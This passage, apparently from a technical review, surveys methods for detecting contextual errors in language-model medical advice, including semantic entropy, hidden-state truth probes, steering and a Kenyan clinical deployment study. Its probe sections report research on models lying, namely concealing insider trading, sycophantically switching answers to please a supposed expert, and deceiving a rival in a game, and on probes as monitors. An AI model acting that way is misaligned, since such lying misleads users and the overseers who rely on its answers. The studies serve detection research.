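| Samples that allow for warfarin | Most common advice | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | Ibuprofen | 0 |
| 1 of 10 | Ibuprofen | 0.33 |
| 3 of 10 | Ibuprofen | 0.61 |
| 5 of 10 | Tie | 0.69 |
| 7 of 10 | Paracetamol | 0.61 |
| 10 of 10 | Paracetamol | 0 |

Semantic entropy is the same for a model that always ignores the patient's warfarin as for one that always accounts for it. It is also the same whether three or seven out of ten answers account for the drug, although the most common advice is wrong in the first case and right in the second. Semantic entropy therefore detects a deciding fact only when that fact changes some of the answers but not all of them.

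Ten samples can also miss an answer a model gives only occasionally. If the model recommends paracetamol 10% of the time, the chance that none of ten samples includes that recommendation is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

The grouping step puts "Take ibuprofen" and "Take ibuprofen unless you're on a blood thinner" in different groups, because the second does not imply the first. A model that adds the exception only some of the time therefore gets a higher uncertainty score, which is useful here. Elsewhere the same strictness causes false alarms. When Farquhar and colleagues asked when a television service had launched, the method counted "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers and wrongly flagged the answer as uncertain.

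### Errors that a model repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied wrong answers that a model repeats, in meaning, on every sample. They call these self-consistent errors. They collected wrong answers to science questions from a set called SciQ and to trivia questions from TriviaQA, then sampled the model 15 more times on each question. If all 15 samples meant the same as the original answer, the error was self-consistent. If any differed, it was inconsistent. The team then tested error detectors on each kind separately, with equal numbers of errors in the two test sets. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on SciQ:

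| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |

The drop for semantic entropy follows almost by definition. An error that the model repeats every time has an entropy of 0, so it can tie with a right answer but never outscore it. If every error scored 0, the AUROC would be half the share of right answers that also scored 0, which can't exceed 0.5. In practice, some errors score above 0 because a fresh set of samples sometimes includes a different answer. The drops for token probability and P(True) are more informative, because Tan and colleagues didn't use either measure to sort the errors. These drops suggest that the model treats the repeated errors much like its correct answers.

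Larger models don't seem to solve the problem. Across nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer with size, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the errors in larger models.

A second model can help, because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues had a second model read each question and answer, trained a probe on its hidden states, and combined that probe with one for the original model. On the self-consistent errors in the table, the combination reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.79 for the original model's probe alone.

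Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that Qwen3 models are more likely to get stuck on one wrong answer when they reason, meaning that they write out intermediate steps before answering. Reasoning can be switched on or off in these models, so the same model can be compared with and without it. Althoubi sampled eight answers to each of 1,171 problems and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. For example, if five answers are wrong and four of those give the same value, the chance that two of the five picked at random match is (4 × 3) ÷ (5 × 4), or 0.6.

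This chance was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons, across two model sizes and five sets of problems. For the smaller model, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on a set of mathematics problems and from 0.65 to 0.77 on graduate-level science questions. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, and the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell by a factor of 2.7 on average. So there are fewer errors to catch, but resampling is less likely to expose those that remain. Token probability also became less trustworthy. In the smaller model, a high probability for the final answer was a sign that the answer was right when reasoning was off, but wrong when reasoning was on.

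Common misconceptions produce a similar failure. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tempt models to repeat popular myths. For the model Qwen2-7B, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of only 0.58. P(True) reached 0.64 in the same comparison and 0.48 in a separate analysis, against 0.93 to 0.95 on three ordinary question sets. Cho and colleagues explain that when a model confidently asserts a myth, any score based on its output reflects what the model believes and not whether the belief is correct. (Probes did much better on these questions.)

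All three studies used factual or mathematical questions, and none was designed to test whether advice fits a particular person. A popular myth is false no matter who asks about it, but it is true that ibuprofen relieves knee pain, even when the person asking shouldn't take it.

### Whether models repeat contextual errors

These results apply to contextual errors only if a model that misses a deciding fact gives the same general advice each time. There is some reason to expect this, because general advice is by definition at least as good on average as any alternative, so the text that models learn from probably recommends it often. But an unusual case could also lead a model to give inconsistent answers, and resampling would then work well for detecting the error.

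*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) comes close to testing the premise for facts stated in the prompt. Its 100 medical questions hint at a familiar answer but include a detail that rules it out or leaves it unjustified. One describes a patient who takes a blood thinner, which suggests a brain bleed, but has no brain. The four best models got 48–52% right, and five physicians averaged 66%.

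Kim and colleagues ran each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days between runs, and measured confidence by how much the answers agreed. The models were overconfident, meaning that their answers agreed more than their accuracy justified. A model whose wrong answers varied widely wouldn't look overconfident on this measure.

Overconfidence doesn't prove that the repeated answer was the familiar one, but some of the examples fit that explanation. In a question about an amputated limb, OpenAI's o1 misapplied the usual routine of rechecking a doubtful blood pressure reading, which led it to claim falsely that special cuffs can measure blood pressure on the forehead. The questions are contrived, however, and the models date from 2024.

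The most direct evidence on unstated facts comes from Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues (2026), in *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries*. They withheld some of a simulated patient's symptoms, asked five models for a diagnosis, and repeated each query 500 times. For a patient with a viral throat infection, several of the setups answered "acute tonsillitis" all 500 times, so their entropy and accuracy were both 0. Answers varied much more on the other diagnosis query, about a patient with heart disease. Entropy across broad types of illness reached 1.13 bits (0.78 nats), more than the seven-to-three split produces.

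Both patterns occur, but two diagnosis queries are too few to show which is more common. Confusing two throat infections is also a less serious mistake than giving ibuprofen to someone on warfarin. Still, the experiment shows that a model can be perfectly consistent and wrong when it lacks a fact about the patient.

The experiment also raises a doubt about using a second model to check the first. Without the missing symptoms, four setups (two with GPT-5.5, one with Claude Opus 4.8 and one with Mistral Large) each gave only one diagnosis for the throat infection throughout. If several of them gave the same wrong diagnosis, models from different companies probably made the same mistake. Trivia errors may be particular to one model because they come from quirks in what it learned, but general medical advice is much the same everywhere, so two models could easily share a tendency to recommend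 ibuprofen.

### Where disagreement is informative

Uncertainty estimates work on many clinical questions. *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2025) compared several methods on 1,810 exam questions from eleven health specialties, using ten open models. Semantic entropy performed best overall, even with small models, although its reliability varied by specialty and question type. Token probability can also do well. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* reports AUROCs of 0.82 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for GPT-4o on medical licensing exam questions.

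Exam questions are a favourable test for semantic entropy because they normally include every fact the answer depends on. Many of the errors presumably come from gaps in medical knowledge, and semantic entropy was designed to catch such errors.

In *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o 706 questions about medical images, 15 times each, and discarded every question whose answers had a semantic entropy above 0.3. Accuracy rose from 51.7% to 76.3%, but only 334 questions were left. By those figures, the filter removed about 262 of 341 wrong answers, along with about 110 right ones.

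That is a real gain, but about 79 wrong answers still passed the filter. In one of Wienholt and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o misidentified a scan as "Noncontrast MRI" with an entropy of 0. The benefit also varied between models. On questions about abnormalities, the hardest category for both models tested, filtering raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 13.6% to 36.4%, though only 11 of 125 questions passed. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 12.8% to 9.7%, with 31 questions passing.

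The cut-off matters as well. Wienholt and colleagues used logarithms to base 10, so the seven-to-three split over ibuprofen would score 0.27 and pass. With 15 samples, every split between two answers passes except eight to seven, which barely fails. A cut-off that suits a long list of possible diagnoses can be far too loose for a choice between two painkillers.

The best argument for resampling is that disagreement may come from a deciding fact that the model uses in only some of its answers. Suppose the three answers that recommend paracetamol add "because you take warfarin". That reason is more useful than the entropy score because it identifies the deciding fact. Someone could then check the other seven answers against that fact or ask the model to reconsider in light of it. This can work even when the entropy is too low to trigger a warning, but at least one of the ten answers has to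 mention the warfarin.

### Doubt about the answer and doubt about the case

When the user hasn't mentioned the warfarin, the model may have good reason to give the same answer every time. In the earlier example, a drug helped 90 patients in 100 and harmed the other ten, and treating a patient about whom nothing else was known was the better choice on average. An ideal adviser who had to answer at once would therefore recommend the drug every time, and one patient in ten would be harmed. The adviser's answers would have an entropy of 0, so drawing more of them would not reveal the considerable uncertainty about whether the drug would harm a particular patient.

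To measure that doubt, a developer has to vary the case. For the sore knee, they could list facts that might be true of the user, such as a stomach ulcer, kidney disease or a prescription for warfarin, add each one to the prompt in turn, and see whether the advice changes. If adding "I take warfarin" changes the recommendation from ibuprofen to paracetamol, the original recommendation depends on a fact that nobody has asked about. Farquhar and colleagues suggest a related idea, extending semantic entropy to counterfactual scenarios.

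Suppose that 5% of the people who might send the message take warfarin. Repeating the original prompt gives an entropy of 0. Varying the prompt so that 5% of versions mention warfarin gives 95% ibuprofen and 5% paracetamol, for an entropy of 0.20 nats. That is lower than the 0.33 nats for one dissenting answer in ten, even though the wrong advice here could cause a severe bleed. Entropy reflects how often the advice changes but not how much harm the wrong advice would do, so deciding whether to ask a question requires weighing both.

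This approach can detect that the advice needs a question or a condition attached, but it still can't identify which users take warfarin, because people who type the same words get the same score. It also relies on the model using the fact once somebody adds it. If a model recommends ibuprofen even to people who say they take warfarin, the advice won't change, and the result will be falsely reassuring.

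Sometimes a missing fact makes no difference, and a good adviser should recognize that too. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026), presented at the conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), tested whether models can tell incomplete information from insufficient information. It used medical scoring systems, where the answer can be worked out exactly. One of these, CHADS₂, estimates stroke risk in people with an irregular heartbeat called atrial fibrillation. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and two for an earlier stroke. A total of two or more means high risk.

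An 80-year-old with high blood pressure already has two points, so the risk is high whatever else the record leaves out. If a 60-year-old has high blood pressure but no heart failure or diabetes, and the record doesn't mention strokes, the total is either one or three, and the risk can't be classified without finding out whether the patient has had a stroke. In general, the information is sufficient if the lowest and highest totals that the missing facts allow fall on the same side of the threshold.

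Watanabe and colleagues wrote 188 cases on this plan and gave them to eight models, testing each model only on the scoring systems that it had explained correctly. The ranges below cover the eight models and three styles of prompt:

| Information in the case | Share of correct judgments |
|---|---|
| Complete | 95–100% |
| Incomplete but sufficient | 71–98% |
| Insufficient | 9–75% |

GPT-5.2 scored lowest on the insufficient cases. With a plain prompt, it was right on only 9% of them, compared with 90% of the incomplete but sufficient ones. When Watanabe and colleagues had the models write out their reasoning, 76% of the errors came from assuming a plausible value for a missing fact and drawing a firm conclusion from it. This also supports the idea that models fall back on what is usual. A model that assumes a patient has had no strokes because none are mentioned is making the closed-world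 assumption, just like one that assumes a patient isn't taking warfarin because it isn't mentioned.

Telling models to choose "unable to determine" when unsure raised Llama 4 Maverick's score on cases with insufficient information from 64% to 75%, but lowered its score on cases with incomplete but sufficient information from 83% to 74%. Having the models check their own answers in a separate session didn't help them recognize when information was insufficient.

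Ordinary health questions don't come with a complete list of relevant facts, as a scoring system does. Abbasian and colleagues get their list from a knowledge graph, a database of links between things such as illnesses and symptoms. Training can reward a model for asking questions, but they use a separate agent to ask them, placed between the user and the chatbot. The agent finds the diagnoses that fit what the user has said, asks about symptoms that would distinguish between them, and rules out those that conflict with the replies. It then passes the original question and the new facts to the chatbot.

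On 1,034 simulated patients, the five chatbots put the exact diagnosis first 58–71% of the time with the agent and at most 11% of the time without it. Part of that gap comes from requiring an exact name. When any diagnosis in the same group of related illnesses counted as correct, the figures were 79–81% with the agent and 27–46% without it. Rephrasing the original question made little difference because it didn't add the missing symptoms.

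Unlike real patients, the simulated patients always answered correctly. The agent asked up to five questions about each diagnosis. In a second test, on whether a food was safe for someone with a medical condition, it asked about six on average. Some users would give up before answering them all. The agent is also limited to what its graph contains. If the graph has no link between ibuprofen and warfarin, an agent of this kind will never ask about blood thinners.

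## What probes of a model's internal states detect

Semantic entropy is zero when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Probes avoid this weakness because they use the hidden states behind a single answer. If those states differ when the model writes a falsehood, a probe may detect the difference even when the answer never varies. Contextual errors are harder to detect. "Ibuprofen relieves knee pain" is true even when the patient shouldn't take ibuprofen, so a probe can catch the error only if the hidden states encode whether the advice suits the patient.

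### How to build a truth probe

Most truth probes follow much the same recipe. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, used this version:

1. Collect statements and label each one true or false.
2. Run each statement through a language model and record the hidden states at one layer, meaning one of the model's successive stages of computation. The team chose layer 33 of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. That layer produces 8,192 numbers for each token, which the team averaged over the statement to get a single list, h.
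3. Fit a linear classifier to the lists and their labels.
4. Test it on statements it has not seen, including statements from domains left out of training.

The classifier is a logistic regression:

P(false | h) = σ(w · h + b)

Here w contains one weight for each of the 8,192 numbers, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. The weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, which is why researchers speak of "truth directions".

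*How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that probes are most accurate in the middle layers. More elaborate classifiers seem to add little. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) found that logistic regression, with an AUROC of 0.95, did at least as well as twelve alternatives, and that removing a single direction from the hidden states reduced detection to chance.

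A high score can also come from a flaw in the test set. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, reports AUROCs of at least 0.997 on the question-answering part of HaluEval, a popular set of correct and made-up answers. But Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, reached 0.98 on HaluEval by comparing only the wording of the answers. On HaluBench, a set of freely written answers whose wording did not reveal which were correct, they found that two probes trained on labelled examples still reached 0.91. So probes can detect real errors, but a score near 1 on HaluEval is weak evidence that they do.

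### Five types of truth and two types of lying

Ying and colleagues wanted to know whether models have one general truth direction or a separate one for each subject. They assembled true and false statements of five types:

| Type | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes |
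| Logical | If a = b and b = c, then a equals c | If a = b and b = c, then a never equals c |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
| Ethical | "I told the jury the correct information": this is not wrong | The same action: this is wrong |

Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 1,200 statements for each of the first four types, and the team removed poor ones by hand. The roughly 4,000 ethical items came from an existing collection of everyday moral judgments.

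Probes scored above 0.95 on the type they were trained on and transferred well among all five types. For example, a probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical facts. Some probes also transferred to earlier tests in which a model lies to achieve a goal, such as concealing insider trading.

The team then tried two unusual kinds of lying. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model a science question, then asked it again with a message from a supposed expert who preferred a different answer. They counted it as a lie if the model switched to the expert's answer. The comparison cases used the same question and expert biography, but the expert preferred the model's original answer.

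For expectation-inverted lying, researchers told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. True statements broke this instruction, so the researchers labelled them as lies and labelled false statements as honest. Probes trained on the five types scored only about 0.55 on each kind of lying, close to chance.

With the reversed labels of the expectation-inverted condition, a probe that still tracked literal truth would have scored near 0, and one that tracked the user's expectations would have scored near 1. The actual score was 0.55, near neither, which suggests that one sentence of instructions changed the hidden states enough to make the probe useless.

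When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains, it performed about as well on each as the best specialized probe. One direction therefore works across all these domains, but training on ordinary facts doesn't find it. If a truth probe fails in a new domain, the model's hidden states may still contain the information.

They could also predict almost exactly which transfers would succeed. For probes with weights w₁ and w₂, they computed

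w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

where Σ describes how the hidden states vary and covary in the test domain. This is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. It accounted for 98% of the variation in how well a probe from one domain worked in another. Anyone who wants to know whether a truth probe would detect bad advice could use the same calculation, but they would first need labelled examples of bad advice to train the second probe.

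### From ethical verdicts to appropriate advice

Of the five types, the ethical items are the closest to judgments of appropriateness. The user describes an action and the assistant replies "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong". The probe's input comes from the assistant's reply, but the same two replies are used for every action, so their words alone can't distinguish a true verdict from a false one. Since the probe could distinguish them, the hidden states for the verdict must carry information about the action. Judging whether "take ibuprofen" suits a user on warfarin also requires information from earlier in the conversation.

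But the descriptions are under 100 characters long and contain everything the verdict depends on, whereas the line about warfarin may be one of hundreds in a medical record, or missing. Most people would also give the same verdicts without knowing more. Contextual errors arise when a further fact reverses the usual verdict. For example, giving a jury correct information is normally right, but not if the judge has excluded that evidence. Testing the probe on matched pairs of cases, with and without the reversing fact, would show whether it responds to the details of the case or only to how the action is usually judged.

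Advice also rarely includes a statement that it suits the user. A developer could add one, such as "This is right for this user", after each recommendation and apply the probe to that sentence, much as Hollinsworth and colleagues added questions after an agent's tool calls. It is not known whether the probe would work there. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) describes earlier work in which probes transferred between similar tasks, such as different kinds of factual recall, but failed on dissimilar ones. Ying and colleagues recommend training on the most varied data possible, and warn that probes may still miss new kinds of deception.

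The choice of training examples can also make it unclear what a probe detects, as *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows with a game. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. With allies, the true bit and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so a probe trained only on allies might track either one.

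With rivals the two come apart. For a model that had learned to deceive every rival, a probe trained on allies scored 0.006 at detecting the true bit, which is almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained on allies and rivals together scored 1.000. (It also had about twice as many training examples, so the mixture may not explain the whole improvement.)

If every true statement in a probe's training set is also appropriate to tell the listener, nobody can know from that data whether the probe has learned to detect truth or appropriateness. To separate the two, the set needs true advice that is wrong for the case and false statements that are appropriate, such as dialogue in a story the user requested.

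### Contradictions of a source text

Some probes already compare a statement with the text before it. In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) gave an observer model a source text followed by a sentence that another model had written about it. They trained a probe on the observer's hidden states at the final full stop to detect sentences that the source contradicted or did not support. The method can be applied to any writer's text because it doesn't need the writer's hidden states.

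On news summaries, the probe reached an F1 of 0.97 to 0.99. F1 combines the share of bad sentences a detector catches with the share of its warnings that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. These scores may overstate the probe's accuracy, because GPT-4.1 models invented the unsupported details on request and may have left patterns that made them easier to detect.

The team's other test set, ContraTales, is more relevant to contextual errors. It contains short stories whose last sentence may be logically impossible, as when a bald character goes for a haircut. The story doesn't explicitly rule out a haircut, so recognizing the contradiction requires combining a fact about the character with general knowledge about hair, just as recognizing the problem with ibuprofen requires combining the warfarin use with general knowledge about drugs. F1 fell to 0.75 with a 9-billion-parameter observer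 and 0.84 with a 27-billion-parameter one. Flagging every story would score 0.67 if half of them contained a contradiction.

In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) repeated the approach with real mistakes. They used RAGTruth, a set of nearly 18,000 responses that six models wrote from supplied material and that people checked for unsupported content. AUROC ranged from 0.88 to 0.89 across four observers. Asking the same observers directly whether any part of the response lacked support gave only 0.42 to 0.73.

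Hussain and Kantarcioglu had found that all 22 of their methods scored close to chance on RAGTruth, at 0.43 to 0.57. They used 500 responses in all, while Rathmayr and colleagues trained on 15,090, which may partly explain why the results differ.

A recommendation of ibuprofen doesn't contradict a record that lists warfarin, but the ContraTales result gives some hope that a similar probe could learn to flag it. The probe would need training examples in which recognizing the conflict between the source and the advice requires medical knowledge.

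### What hidden states add to the output

Even a good probe may be redundant if the model's output already contains the same signals. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (October 2026), Li, Ma and Wang measured how much adding a hidden-state probe changed a detector's AUROC. The detector already used five kinds of information: the answer itself, surface features such as its length, its full text, token probabilities together with agreement between samples, and the prompt.

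The two tasks came from cybersecurity. In one, models had to recall the catalogue number of a software weakness or attack technique, and an error was a number that did not exist. In the other, they answered multiple-choice questions. The table shows one result for each task. The first row uses the strongest version of the probe, and the second uses the baseline that included the most text from the answer:

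| Task and model | Probe alone | Output signals | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue numbers, Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.978 | 0.989 | 0.993 |
| Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.792 | 0.769 | 0.808 |

The probe that seemed stronger on its own added less, 0.004 compared with 0.039. The catalogue numbers alone were enough to predict most errors, so the probe had little room to improve the predictions.

Hidden states might be more useful for detecting contextual errors. When a model recommends ibuprofen in every sample, agreement between samples and token probabilities give little indication of an error. Probes also performed better than output scores on the repeated factual errors that Tan and colleagues studied. But none of these tests used advice whose correctness depends on the person, so the size of any gain on such advice is unknown.

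### A probe for hazardous patient messages

Basu, Patel and colleagues (March 2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, trained a probe on the case itself. They asked Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model from Alibaba, whether each of 400 patient messages or notes contained a hazard that needed action. Physicians had judged that 144 did. The hazards included emergencies, overdoses, drug interactions and over-the-counter medicines that were unsafe for the patient.

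A probe at layer 23 separated hazardous from benign messages with an AUROC of 0.98, but the model identified only 65 of the 144 hazards (45%) in its written answers. Basu and colleagues call this difference a 53-point "knowledge-action gap" and conclude that the model encodes near-perfect knowledge of the task without acting on it.

The team averaged the hidden states over the patient's message, though, before the model had written any advice. The probe's score is therefore the same whether the model goes on to recommend an ambulance or tells the patient not to worry, so the probe could not detect bad advice on its own. Combined with the answer, it could still help, for instance by alerting a clinician when the probe indicates a hazard but the model offers reassurance. Basu and colleagues suggest using a probe as an independent monitor in much this way.

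The 53 points are also a difference between two measures, sensitivity and AUROC. Sensitivity, the share of hazards caught, depends on the alarm threshold, while AUROC does not. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) gives an extreme example, a small model that answered "yes" to every question about whether something was valid. Its answers were useless, but the difference between its scores for "yes" and "no" ranked valid items above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.89. Moving the threshold made 81% of the answers correct, without access to hidden states.

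The AUROC of yes-or-no answers is the average of their sensitivity and specificity (the share of benign cases not flagged). For Qwen's answers, this is (0.45 + 0.84) ÷ 2, or about 0.65. Measured by AUROC, the gap is 0.33.

The probe and the model's answers can also be compared fairly at the same false alarm rate. The model's answers raised false alarms on 40 of the 256 benign messages, or 16%. If the probe's threshold is set to match that rate, any hazard it misses scores below at least the 16% of benign messages it flags. The probe scores a hazard below a benign message in only about 1.8% of all pairs, so it can miss at most 0.018 ÷ 0.16, or roughly 12%, of the hazards. It would catch at least 88%, so a large gap remains.

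About half of the reported 53-point gap comes from how the team scored the answers. Their search for fixed phrases such as "call your doctor" missed equivalent advice addressed to a care coordinator, such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A better search raised the model's measured sensitivity from 45% to 73%.

### Hazard or source?

The 400 messages came from two sources, and the hazards were very unevenly divided between them:

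| Source | Hazardous | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a physician for the study | 132 | 68 |
| Real messages from patient encounters | 12 | 188 |

A probe that detected only whether a message was physician-written or real would have an AUROC of 0.83 on this set. It would rank every physician-written hazard above every real benign message, and these pairs make up 67% of all comparisons (132/144 × 188/256). It would tie on the 30% of comparisons where both messages came from the same source, and each tie counts as half.

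The probe's AUROC within each source would show how much this matters. Basu and colleagues break down the model's answers by source, but they report the probe's results only for the pooled set.

The pooled results still limit how much the probe could have gained by recognizing a message's source. Pairing each of the 144 hazards with each of the 256 benign messages gives 36,864 comparisons, and the probe ranked about 680 of them wrongly. Even if all of those errors fell among the 8,976 comparisons between two physician-written cases, the probe's AUROC for those cases would be about 0.92. The model's answers to the same cases have an AUROC of only 0.57, so recognizing the source can't explain the whole result. For the real messages, the same worst case gives an AUROC of about 0.70, and only 12 of those messages contained a hazard.

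Vocabulary could explain more of it. One physician wrote all 200 study cases, and a message about an overdose contains different words from a routine one. The probe scored 0.96 at the first layer, where the model has done little processing, and only 0.98 at its best layer. By the same arithmetic, the first-layer score within the physician-written cases was at least 0.85. Much of what the probe detected may therefore be alarming words rather than an understanding of the danger.

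*Structured but Silent* (2026) compares probes that predict which capabilities a user's request calls for with a classifier that only counts words. On ordinary requests to Llama 3.1 8B, the probes were right 94% of the time and the word counter 83%. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording, accuracy fell to 60% for the probes and 39% for the word counter. The probes had learned something beyond vocabulary, but they still depended on it heavily. A similar control would help in testing probes for hazards, using calm messages that describe a real danger, such as a casual mention of taking warfarin with ibuprofen, and frightening messages that describe nothing serious.

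### Attempts to steer the model

If the hidden states contain the right information, changing them might correct the answer. Basu and colleagues tried four ways of doing this, and the results were poor:

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressing medical concepts in Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Amplifying hazard-related features in Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
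| Shifting Qwen's layer 22 towards successful cases | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Shifting Qwen's layer 23 in a similar way, more strongly | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Steerling-8B is a model with built-in medical concepts that a user can turn up or down. Suppressing random concepts corrected 26 missed hazards, compared with 17 for relevant concepts, so the corrections probably came from disturbing the model in general.

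The last method did best but left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected, and the team ran out of computing time before testing a random shift of the same strength. The comparison also covers only hazardous cases. A change that made the model recommend urgent care to everyone would correct every missed hazard, so judging whether the 19 corrections are an improvement requires a count of new false alarms.

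Ying and colleagues found something similar for truth in a smaller Llama model. Pushing the hidden states along domain-specific directions slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers, while pushing them along the general truth direction slightly reduced it. A direction that predicts whether a statement is true need not be one the model uses to generate text.

### Facts that a model has but does not apply

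Models' answers alone provide better evidence that models fail to use what they know. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, July 2026) gives the example of someone who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking. The error is contextual because walking such a short distance is normally sensible, but here the car has to be at the car wash.

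The explanation that Hu and colleagues propose is that a common pattern in the training text (short distance, so walk) crowds out a rarer one (car wash, so bring the car). In simplified form, their model of the process is:

P(shortcut answer) / P(correct answer) ≳ frequency of the shortcut pattern / frequency of the correct pattern

If the first pattern were 20 times as common as the second, the odds would favour walking by at least 20 to 1. The derivation assumes that nothing else in the prompt shifts the balance between the two patterns. That can't be true in general, because models sometimes get such questions right. The team also couldn't measure the frequencies, because the training data of the models they tested is not public.

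Each of 500 everyday questions offered two options and included the fact that decided between them. In one question, a mechanic is waiting at a ramp to watch a tractor's drive belt under load, and the tempting mistake is to walk there without the tractor. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 3.6% of the questions wrong, GPT-5.2 8.8%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 16.2% and DeepSeek V3.2 36.4%.

Hu and colleagues wrote another 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists to check whether models lacked knowledge or failed to apply it. Each question gave a description that broadly fitted both scientists and a fact that ruled one out. A simple version describes a physicist who did not formulate special relativity and offers Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as answers. The team also asked a separate question about the deciding fact for each scientist.

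With little reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the wrong scientist 24% of the time. In 61% of these errors, it had answered both separate questions correctly. That share ranged from 36% to 80% across all models and settings. Models got both separate questions wrong in at most 5.5% of their errors. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, six of the eight model settings made no errors.

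Models made fewer mistakes when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, which counts against the simplest version of the frequency explanation. Hu and colleagues infer that the shortcut is a link between a person and a particular award, field or institution, rather than a preference for well-known names.

*Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap for cultural associations. When asked directly, models matched an item to the related identity, but they picked that identity 22 to 63 percentage points less often when they had to use the association in a decision. The gap existed before the training that turns a model into an assistant.

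These results suggest that a probe for appropriateness should test whether the model has combined the relevant facts. One probe might correctly detect that the model has registered the patient's warfarin use, and another that it has encoded ibuprofen's bleeding risk, yet the model could still recommend ibuprofen. Neither probe would reveal the error, which is the failure to combine the two facts.

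Hu and colleagues also tested existing detectors on the scientist questions, using answers from Llama 3.1 8B:

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.53 |
| Three detectors based on hidden states | 0.57–0.66 |
| Checker with both scientists' full profiles | 0.99 |

One of the three hidden-state detectors scored 0.65, using a design that had scored at least 0.997 on HaluEval. The three scored slightly higher, from 0.57 to 0.73, on questions where the model had shown that it knew both relevant facts.

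The checker had information that the other detectors lacked, so its score doesn't prove that its method is better. The wrong answers were also ordinary falsehoods about who fits a description, and the team did not run the detectors on the everyday questions. Still, the difference suggests that, for the sore knee, a separate checker could use the user's medication list and a reference on drug interactions to compare ibuprofen with the alternatives.

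## Medical advice that follows the guideline but is wrong for the patient

A clinical guideline is a professional or public body's set of recommendations for managing a condition, based mainly on research on groups of patients. Advice that follows a guideline is usually sound, but it can leave a particular patient worse off than an alternative would. Guidelines include many exceptions, such as allergies and pregnancy, but they cannot anticipate every patient. Two studies that measured both guideline agreement and safety suggest that a developer who checked advice only against the guideline, without the patient's record, would miss most of the bad advice.

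### An AI adviser in Kenyan clinics

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a tool that let clinicians at 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi send a patient's notes to GPT-4o, which suggested diagnoses, tests and treatments. Kenyan physicians later reviewed 1,469 of these consultations from 2024. They judged that 1,455 responses (99%) fully or mostly agreed with local guidelines and that 115 (7.8%) contained potentially harmful recommendations.

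Only 14 responses departed from the guidelines, so at least 101 of the 115 harmful responses followed them. A filter that blocked every departure would have stopped at most 12% of the harmful responses.

That doesn't make the other 88% contextual errors. The reviewers recorded these concerns, sometimes several for one response:

| Concern | Responses | Contextual error? |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate medication | 54 | Some may be |
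| Critical possible diagnosis left out | 37 | Mostly omissions |
| Incorrect diagnosis | 17 | No, a false statement about the patient |
| Incorrect or unsafe dose | 6 | Some may be |
| Inappropriate test | 3 | Some may be |
| Culturally or contextually inappropriate | 3 | Yes |
| Other | 24 | Unknown |

The medication errors are the hardest to classify. Recommending an antibiotic for a cold is bad advice for anyone, whereas recommending a standard drug that a particular patient cannot take is a contextual error. The published counts combine both kinds of error.

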